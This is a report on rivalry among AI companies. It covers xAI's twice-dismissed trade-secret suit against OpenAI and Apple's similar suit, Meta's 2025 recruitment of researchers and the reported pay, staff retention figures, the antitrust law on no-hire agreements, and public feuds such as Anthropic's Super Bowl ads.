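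xAI filed a longer complaint later that month. It listed the secrets in more detail, among them the code for its chatbot Grok, its methods for tuning Grok for safety, and the cabling and cooling of its data centres. It also described its precautions, such as limiting who could see the code and making departing staff certify that they had returned everything. Those additions strengthened its case that it had secrets and had protected them. They did less for the claim that OpenAI had taken any. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI now asserted that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems, but a judge will not credit an assertion like that without facts to support it.

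### The two dismissals

Lin dismissed the longer complaint on 24 February 2026 because it did not adequately allege misappropriation by OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She saw no facts to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to steal, or that any of the former xAI employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI, and she found the shared recruiter and the timing insufficient.

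The claims about the other six employees were weaker than those about Li and Fraiture. Two had kept xAI work chats on their own devices and later shared the information with an unidentified third party. Another tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centres after he had started at OpenAI. xAI did not claim that two of the others had taken anything. Lin reasoned that holding OpenAI responsible for what recruits did before they joined would put any company at risk whenever it hired somebody who had improperly kept files from an old job.

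xAI also could not hold OpenAI liable as Li's employer, because OpenAI had withdrawn his offer and he never worked there. Tishler notes that xAI's early success against Li protected its code by keeping him out of OpenAI, but xAI also lost the chance to argue that he had used the code on OpenAI's behalf.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to try again. xAI asked for six more months to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have looked into the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

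xAI built its final complaint around Li's alleged presentation. It argued that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4, which came out that July, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good answers. This repaired part of the earlier gap, since a presentation to OpenAI's engineers would at least put the secrets in front of OpenAI. The theory now depended on whether OpenAI had induced Li to reveal them or knew that he was doing so.

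On 15 June Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to leak secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed any. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she said it was routine to ask candidates about their work, and that such a request did not imply pressure to leak. Treating it otherwise could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the Act. OpenAI had denied that the presentation took place, but Lin did not need to settle that, because xAI would lose even if it had. She did not let xAI try again, calling another attempt "futile".

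### The bill and the appeal

On 13 July 2026 xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said that the suit "should never have been filed".

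The Act lets a successful defendant recover its legal fees if the other side sued in bad faith. Courts disagree about what that means, but Beck Reed Riden's survey of the cases suggests that most require both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive, and that they seldom award fees. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit overturned a fee award because a meritless claim was not enough by itself. OpenAI can cite Lin's remark that xAI should have investigated first, and Musk's other lawsuits against OpenAI. xAI can answer that its suspicions were not invented, since Lin thought it might have a case against some of its former employees. OpenAI's request seems unlikely to succeed. The money is trivial to either company, but a finding of bad faith would support OpenAI's claim that Musk sues to harm a competitor.

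xAI's best hope on appeal is probably the argument that Lin asked for too much too soon. A company rarely has a rival's internal messages before it sues, and it can usually get them only if its complaint survives. The difficulty is that xAI had several chances to add facts, and judges generally do not let a plaintiff sue first and look for the evidence afterwards. Appeals to the Ninth Circuit often take a year or more.

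### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI over similar allegations four days before OpenAI asked for its legal fees. Apple is not usually counted as a frontier developer, but its case also depends on connecting an employee's conduct to the new employer's.

OpenAI's lawyers again argued that the plaintiff had confused the two. In their motion to dismiss, quoted on Reece's blog (2026), they said many of the former employees had been trying to help Apple, at its request, by making sure colleagues could carry on their work without them. They also raised an issue that had not decided the xAI case, arguing that Apple's supposed secrets were "generic categories of the product-development process" and not specific information that the law protects. If a court agrees, the trade-secret claim will fail regardless of what anyone took.

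In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple seems to be trying to avoid the weakness that defeated xAI's case. But naming more employees does not fix that weakness, and xAI's allegations about eight were not enough. Apple would have a stronger case with evidence that OpenAI's managers asked for the material or that its teams used it.

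By October OpenAI was making accusations of its own. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported its claim that a former employee had taken files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. The allegation that the information reached Apple goes further than anything Lin found in the xAI complaint she dismissed in February, but OpenAI would still have to show that Apple knew, or should have known, where the information came from. OpenAI's own lawyers had made the same argument against xAI a year earlier.

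The allegations on both sides remain unproven. OpenAI may be right about its former worker and Apple about some of its former workers, since hundreds of people move between these companies and a few will keep files they should not. OpenAI may also have raised the matter when it did mainly to put pressure on Apple.

### What a dismissed complaint shows

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation of the law. Lin therefore did not decide whether Li stole xAI's secrets or whether OpenAI received them. OpenAI went further than Lin when it called the suit "baseless" and part of a "campaign of harassment", since she wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees".

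The dismissals are still some evidence in OpenAI's favour, though not strong evidence. xAI filed three complaints over six months, and in the case against Li it had permission from September 2025 to seek evidence from third parties. If an OpenAI recruiter had asked Li for code in writing, xAI would have had a fair chance of finding the message. But the FBI had seized Li's devices before xAI sued, Li could refuse to answer questions, and Signal users can set their messages to delete themselves. The public record fits either an engineer who copied files for his own reasons or a recruiter who was careful about what he or she put in writing.

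A conviction of Li would help xAI's case against him by establishing that he took its secrets, but it would not show what OpenAI knew. Evidence that came out in a prosecution, such as messages recovered from his phones, could matter much more than the verdict.

### Effects on hiring and on secrecy

Lin's rulings are reassuring for employers. Neither hiring several people from one rival in a single summer nor asking them in interviews what they worked on is enough to make a developer liable. The rulings also give developers an incentive not to ask what a recruit has kept, because a company that never asks is less likely to have "reason to know" about stolen files, although it runs a risk if the recruit then uses them at work. Sensible companies will probably tell recruits in writing to bring nothing with them, which protects both employers.

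Engineers who move have more to fear. Li lost his job offer, faced a criminal investigation and had to give his former employer access to his accounts, all before any court had decided whether he had done anything wrong. Engineers who copied nothing may also worry, because xAI's complaint covered people it accused of little more than changing jobs. OpenAI's lawyers said xAI was suing to intimidate its staff out of leaving. That may have been one purpose, but a company that believes an engineer uploaded its entire code base has an obvious reason to sue him anyway. If xAI hoped to stop people from leaving, it had little success at the top. According to The Next Web, all 11 of its original co-founders had left by June 2026.

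The suits do more damage to trust in the handling of secrets. xAI has reason to fear that its code was in the personal account of a man about to join OpenAI, its competitor. That would be alarming even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, and xAI would struggle to find out if it had.

In older industries, a company can sometimes detect from outside that a competitor is using its secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which a former chief executive of WeRide, a self-driving car company, allegedly copied its code and started a competitor. Ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, the competitor demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. It had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof as WeRide. The judge found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction before trial.

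Similar clues would be much harder to find in a language model. Developers release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. Even a model's makers often cannot explain which part of its training produced a given ability, and the techniques most worth stealing, such as a better reinforcement learning method, may leave no visible trace in the product. An engineer can also legally carry much of this in his head, as long as he draws on general skill and not on his old employer's secrets, but the line between the two is blurry.

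Rivals can also learn from each other without hiring away engineers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports audible gasps in the courtroom when Musk admitted, at his trial against OpenAI, that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. xAI, which was accusing OpenAI of taking its secrets through engineers, had itself been learning directly from OpenAI's models. Whether distillation breaks trade-secret law is a separate question, but xAI's use of it is unlikely to have made OpenAI more willing to show xAI anything it did not have to.

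## Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign and the market for researchers

Most hiring between AI companies leads to no lawsuit or accusation of copying files. xAI's accusations against engineers who left for OpenAI were an exception. Meta ran the largest hiring campaign without such disputes in the summer of 2025, when it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple, in a few cases for hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's leaders were upset, but Meta had not promised them that it wouldn't recruit their staff, and such a promise would probably have been illegal.

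### How Meta built the team

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models, to a lukewarm reception. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. They spoke for about 44 minutes, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. His first principle was that a few very good people matter more than a large team, and his second was to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg also needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their jobs. This account comes from a friendly podcast interview in October 2026 and may make the plan look tidier than it did at the time.

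In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, and Wang, Scale's co-founder, moved to Meta. O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (2025) put the price at $14.3 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounded it to about $15 billion and reported that the shares carried no votes. Wang received more than $5 billion in cash and equity from the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). This was mostly payment for his stake in the company, so it is weak evidence of what researchers earn.

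The deal worried Scale's other customers, including Google and OpenAI, because Scale labelled their data, and anyone who knows what data a developer is buying can guess what it is trying to teach its models. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using Scale. Nobody had shown that Scale passed customer information to Meta, and Meta's non-voting stake gave it no obvious right to ask for any, but Google apparently did not want to rely on Scale keeping its information private.

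Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo at the end of June, writing that he was committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The new group absorbed Meta's existing AI teams, and the memo named 11 recruits. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Meta had also hired Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who had been running Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence.

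A week after the memo, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who managed Apple's AI models, was leaving for Meta, which had also just hired Yuanzhi Li from OpenAI. In late July, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the original ChatGPT, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence group (Wagner, 2025).

There is no reliable total for the researchers Meta recruited. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), an automated count of press reports, found 21 direct moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026, seven of them from OpenAI to Meta. Seven is certainly too low, since Zuckerberg's first memo alone listed seven people from OpenAI. The true figure is still small compared with OpenAI's workforce, but the campaign mattered because of who left.

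### The $100 million dispute

In mid-June Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had "started making giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with $100 million signing bonuses and even more in annual pay (Fortune (2025)). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). Siegler quotes a fuller transcript in which Bosworth called the claim "just a lie". Bosworth said Meta had a small number of leadership jobs that paid a premium, and that the $100 million combined several kinds of pay and was not a sign-on bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, also denied the signing bonus (Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*).

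A signing bonus is cash that a recruit gets for joining. A multi-year stock award is a promise of shares that she receives in instalments, a process called vesting, and she normally loses any unvested shares if she leaves. A researcher with a "$100 million offer" might get the whole sum in cash on arrival, or get shares that vest evenly over four years. In the second case, she would have about $25 million after one year, depending on the share price, and would lose the other $75 million if she quit.

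The largest reported packages were multi-year deals. Bloomberg put Pang's at $200 million over several years, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, got $250 million over four years. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times report that up to $100 million of that could come in the first year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down an offer of up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch joined Meta that October on terms that neither side has published.

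These figures come from anonymous sources, and some depend on targets or on Meta's share price. They are also unusually high. Fortune put median annual pay for a Meta research scientist at around $400,000, and Deitke's package averaged roughly 150 times that per year.

Altman seems to have been right that $100 million offers existed but wrong to call them signing bonuses, and he probably exaggerated how many people got them. Bosworth himself conceded that Meta was using the figure for a few jobs, so "just a lie" was too strong. Both men had an interest in how the offers were described. Altman's version implied that anyone who left OpenAI had done so for money, and Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who might reasonably have wondered why they weren't paid as much. Altman had also said that Meta was failing to win over his staff, but before the end of the month Fortune (2025) relayed a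 Bloomberg report that four OpenAI researchers had gone to Meta.

The dispute was over a minor point, but it bears on how far to trust the companies' public statements. People at both companies knew exactly what the offers contained, yet their executives gave incompatible accounts in public within two weeks.

### Why a researcher can be worth $200 million

Pay like this can make sense because researchers direct the use of very expensive computers. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, for example, a researcher whose method does the same work with 2% less computing saves it $200 million a year. A package averaging $62.5 million a year, like Deitke's, would pay for itself with a saving of a little over 0.6%.

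Actual budgets are much larger. Witman reports that Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, although this pays for buildings and equipment that last for years and also serve its advertising business. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also argues that high salaries are rational for companies planning to spend tens of billions.

The calculation has two weak points. First, Meta has to pick the right person before she has found the method. If only one recruit in ten finds anything worth 2%, the expected gain falls to $20 million a year for each recruit, and Deitke's package looks like a mistake. Second, the advantage lasts only until competitors discover the method or hire somebody who knows it. One year of a $200 million gain does not cover a $250 million contract, but four years would cover it three times over. High pay therefore makes the most sense for a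 company that can keep both its researchers and its secrets, which is harder when other companies also offer high pay.

Meta also stood to lose a lot of money if it failed. By Wang's account to Witman's podcast source, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeatedly took him aside at the end of 2025 to warn him that a poor model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A company facing such a loss will spend heavily on the few people who might prevent it.

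### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a message obtained by Wired that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Altman wrote in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", and hinted that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay, according to Semafor. OpenAI did improve its pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI offered more stock than its competitors, let new employees' stock options vest sooner and gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

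When a recruit's stock starts vesting immediately, joining is less risky, but she also loses less if she leaves after a few months.

Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic could hold to this principle more easily than most companies, because its employees held stock in a fast-growing private business and relatively few of them wanted to leave. By August 2026 some researchers were seeking jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI to get equity before a stock market listing. Amodei was reportedly worried that new people were joining for the money, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

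Anthropic did keep more of its staff, though the evidence usually cited predates Meta's campaign. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, published its retention figures in May 2025. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes more recent figures from Zeki, a British data company that counted how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

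| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki, from Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Zeki's ratios of hires to departures favor fast-growing companies. If two companies each lose 100 people in a year, and one hires 1,000 while the other only replaces those who left, their ratios are 10 and 1 even if staff are equally likely to quit. Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown about 152% a year and DeepMind's about 27%. DeepMind's ratio also comes from a later and worse period than the others. But it was about 12 in 2023, so DeepMind's position has still deteriorated a great deal.

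SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. The firm acknowledged that a fashionable young company would attract people from larger, older ones. In August 2025, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that Meta had also gained engineers, with two joining over the previous year for each one who left.

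### How Meta's recruits fared

Some soon went back. Keenable reported that Avi Verma, Ethan Knight and Chaya Nayak moved from Meta to OpenAI in August 2025. Pang followed them after about seven months at Meta, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. He worked for Apple, Meta and OpenAI within a year. If most of his reported $200 million was to vest over several years, he probably gave up most of it, unless OpenAI compensated him.

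Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 recruits in Zuckerberg's memo, left to start a company, which he announced in August 2026, according to *小扎7亿重金挖来* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 智东西. Tulloch decided to leave in September, after less than a year. He had put off leaving until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

Meta kept hiring in the meantime. In April 2026 three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, agreed to join Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Four months later Meta hired Luke Metz, another OpenAI researcher, who was to report to Wang (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

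The group began releasing models in April 2026. The first included Muse Spark, which reasons over images as well as text, and separate models that generate images and video. The Muse app came out in the United States on 8 September, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. In October, more than 15 months after Zuckerberg's memo, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the group's models that it calls frontier-class.

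The campaign probably helped Meta catch up, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Meta's capital spending was on course to nearly double the same year, and better computers improve models no matter which researchers use them. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* also noted that Meta was paying Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rent AI models.

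### Raids on start-ups and on Google

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded with several former colleagues, was a frequent target. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. Young labs are vulnerable, according to Fortune (2026), because even after raising huge sums they can't offer many employees as much cash as OpenAI, Google or Meta can, and their stock is riskier.

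The January departures were acrimonious. Wired reported an allegation, which it could not verify, that confidential information had gone from Thinking Machines to competitors. OpenAI told its staff that it did not share the start-up's concerns. Neither company sued, so no court has tested the allegation. Seven months later Metz left OpenAI for Meta. He had worked at three labs in eight months, and The Next Web found no report of what Meta paid him. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, said the job was affecting her health. A few days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

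Google lost two famous researchers within a day of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). By Zeki's count, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the following summer and the months before it went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

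Recruiting by rival companies explains only part of this movement. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, sinking morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Some had joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products. Some researchers also told Axios that they had a limited time to profit from their expertise before AI took over more of the work, which gave them a reason to accept a good offer whether or not the companies were feuding.

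### Why a hiring truce would probably be illegal

Companies in older industries could deter raids with non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and a state law that took effect in 2024 extends the rule to contracts signed elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, as long as she does not use or disclose her old employer's trade secrets.

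British law is less favorable to employees because courts there can enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used such clauses to stop some departing staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year, on full pay. DeepMind could do this because each clause was a contract between the company and its own employee.

Agreements between employers fall under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. For most agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, without considering any justification. Employers compete for workers much as shops compete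 for customers. If two of them simply agree not to hire each other's staff, they divide up the market, and workers lose offers that would have raised their pay.

Silicon Valley companies have tried to limit recruiting from one another before. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees. The companies settled at once, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. According to emails from a later class action, Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, complained in 2007 to Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Schmidt asked his staff to stop it, and Google's head of recruiting promised to fire the recruiter within the hour.

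The class action covered about 64,000 workers. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a proposed settlement of $324.5 million as too small. The next year she approved $415 million from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel, or roughly $6,500 a worker before legal fees. Since 2016 the Justice Department has treated standalone no-hire agreements as possible crimes, although juries have mostly declined to convict.

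AI developers that agreed to stop recruiting each other's employees would be repeating what Apple and Google did, with far more money at stake per person. They could say the truce was meant to protect safety, but a court would probably ask why safety required them to hold down researchers' pay. However, two companies that lent each other engineers for a joint safety test could probably agree not to recruit those engineers during the project, because the restriction would be a reasonable part of a legitimate collaboration. Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers was lawful because he decided it alone. If he and Altman had agreed on it, it would have looked much like wage-fixing.

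Talent raids are weak evidence that the cooperative norm has broken down, because even companies on excellent terms would have to compete for staff, and the Asilomar principle on races does not forbid it. Meta's campaign may still have made a race harder to avoid, since it helped Meta, which had fallen behind, move back towards the frontier under a chief executive who had promised to do what it took to lead.

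### Secrets, resentment and former colleagues

Raids do the most damage to developers' ability to trust researchers with secrets. Meta's chief scientist knows how OpenAI built ChatGPT. No court order can erase that knowledge, and OpenAI cannot check whether he uses it. A developer that expects to lose people has a reason to tell fewer of them about its work and to publish less. DeepMind did something like this in April 2025, before Meta's campaign. The Financial Times, which Nolan cites, reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products, and some of that work would presumably have helped people working on safety elsewhere.

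The secrecy may even have encouraged departures. Zeki's founder pointed out that DeepMind's hiring position worsened over the same period as its publication rules tightened. Pay offers were also rising then, so the correlation doesn't show that the rules were the cause, but a researcher who wants to publish has a reason to leave a lab that no longer lets her.

Chen's comparison of the recruiting to a burglary suggests real resentment, though how long it lasted is unclear. OpenAI was hiring people back from Meta within weeks. The companies also buy each other's services and invest in each other, and Axios describes them as a single "tightly connected ecosystem". Executives may be angry about a raid and still do business with the company responsible.

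The argument that safety benefits when researchers move between labs is plausible but has less support. Researchers take good habits with them as well as secrets, and an engineer who has run careful tests at one company can argue for them at the next. Parekh argues in *AI: ‘Missionaries vs Mercenaries’* that labs converge when the same few hundred people rotate through all of them. He means this as a warning to companies that pay for an advantage, but convergence on safety practices would be welcome.

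The best-known move over safety came in 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). His move took safety expertise away from the company he thought needed it. If the people who care most about safety keep choosing the same employer, their ideas will concentrate there instead of spreading. Meta's best-known recruits came mainly to build models, and the Stargate leaders who joined in 2026 came to supply computing.

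Former employees can also help a lab decide whether to trust a rival's statements. Someone who spent three years at the rival has a good idea whether its safety claims are true, even if she cannot lawfully give the details, and her new colleagues may find her reassurance more convincing than a press release. But people who have just quit are not neutral, and firsthand knowledge can reduce trust, as it did with Amodei's opinion of Altman.

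Personal ties have a mixed record as well. Wang was once Altman's roommate, according to Bloomberg, but he still recruited Altman's staff. Friendships between people who have shared an office may matter more among less senior employees. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a joint letter about the pace of AI development while their employers were still recruiting from each other.

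## Public attacks, election money and cut-off access

Bosworth's quarrel with Altman over signing bonuses lasted about two weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic spent months in 2026 publicly questioning each other's honesty. People connected with the two companies also paid for opposing election campaigns, and Anthropic had already cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Musk quarrelled with both companies. Apart from Bosworth, the leaders of Meta and Google DeepMind took little part in the public attacks.

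### The Super Bowl advertisements

By early February 2026 OpenAI had begun testing ads in a cheaper tier of ChatGPT, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Anthropic responded with four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl on 8 February. Each opens with a single word, such as "Betrayal" or "Deception". Someone then asks an actor playing a chatbot for personal advice, and the actor answers helpfully for a moment before trying to sell a product. The commercials carry the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." and do not name OpenAI. In *Claude is a space to think*, a post that accompanied the campaign, Anthropic promised to keep ads and sponsored links out of conversations with Claude.

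Altman replied on X on 4 February that the commercials had made him laugh but were "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's most important principle for ads ruled out what they showed (Field, 2026, *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic's 'funny' Super Bowl ads*). He accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" and of being authoritarian. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, added, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

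Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said on *Good Morning America* that the campaign was not about OpenAI or "any other company other than us" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). That is hard to believe, because the slogan makes sense only if some other chatbot is getting ads. Anthropic's San Francisco billboards in May 2025 had already described it as "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to Altman's removal and return in 2023.

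Before the game, somebody put up a fake trade-press website with an invented story that OpenAI had changed its Super Bowl commercial at the last minute. Rouch and the reporter named as its author both disowned the story.

### The summit photograph and Amodei's private remarks

On 19 February, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the technology executives on stage join hands and raise them for a photograph. Altman and Amodei stood next to each other but did not join hands. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Meta's Alexandr Wang did take part. Altman told reporters that he had been confused about what they were meant to do. The picture spread widely, but it is poor evidence of anything beyond the two men's dislike of each other.

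In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, Hagey reported that Amodei had compared the court fight between Altman and Musk to Hitler against Stalin when speaking to colleagues, and had likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He had called a $25 million donation by Brockman to a pro-Trump political group "evil". Inside Anthropic, the strategy was to present the company as the "healthy alternative". Amodei also called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff about its contract with the Pentagon.

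Hagey's article relies on current and former employees and people close to the leaders, so it also reflects their grudges, but it explains why Amodei is so ready to believe the worst. In 2018, he agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Another time, Altman accused Amodei and his sister of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and named an executive as his source. The Amodeis called her in, and she said she had no idea what he meant. Altman then denied having said it.

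According to the same history, when Altman made Amodei vice president of research in November 2019, he told the board that Amodei had agreed to stop disparaging colleagues' projects he didn't believe in. The truce collapsed within months, even though the two men shared an employer, a building and a board that could hear complaints, none of which rival chief executives have in common.

### Musk against both

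Musk's exchanges with Altman have mostly happened on X, which Musk owns. When Musk's group bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in February 2025, Altman offered to buy X, formerly Twitter, for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the bid, and Musk called him a "swindler".

In August 2025, shortly before his companies sued Apple and OpenAI, Musk posted that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach the top of the App Store. Altman replied that he had heard allegations that Musk manipulated X to help his own companies, and Musk called him a liar. Altman then taunted Musk by offering to apologise if he signed an affidavit that he had never ordered changes to X's algorithm to hurt competitors or help himself. The taunt was well designed because a false affidavit, unlike most false posts, can have legal consequences.

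When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, Musk replied that its AI was "misanthropic and evil" and biased against white people, Asians and men, among others.

### Which attacks can be checked

Some of these attacks are factual claims that an outsider could test. Others are judgments about a rival's motives, which outsiders can debate but rarely settle, and a few are insults.

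| Attack | Made by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercials are "clearly dishonest" | Altman, February 2026 | Checkable in part |
| Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" | Altman, February 2026 | Checkable |
| Only OpenAI can reach the top of the App Store | Musk, August 2025 | Checkable |
| Rivals are like tobacco companies that know their product is harmful | Amodei, reported March 2026 | Judgement of motive |
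| "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." | Rouch, February 2026 | Judgement of motive |
| Altman is a "swindler" | Musk, February 2025 | Insult |
| Musk against Altman is like Hitler against Stalin | Amodei, reported March 2026 | Insult |

Musk's claim about the App Store was false, because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had reached first place in the American store in January 2025. In their lawsuit, his companies make the weaker claim that Apple gives ChatGPT an unfair advantage. No court has ruled on that claim.

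The dispute over the commercials is harder to judge. The slogan was accurate about OpenAI, since ads were coming to ChatGPT. But the scenes show a chatbot breaking off its advice to make a sale, which is inaccurate if OpenAI keeps to its principle. Viewers expect satire to exaggerate, but those who knew nothing about OpenAI's plans could easily have misunderstood them. The slogan's other half, "But not to Claude", is a promise about the future, and eMarketer's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* noted that Anthropic had left itself room to reconsider. It would have been fair to call the commercials misleading, but "clearly dishonest" went too far.

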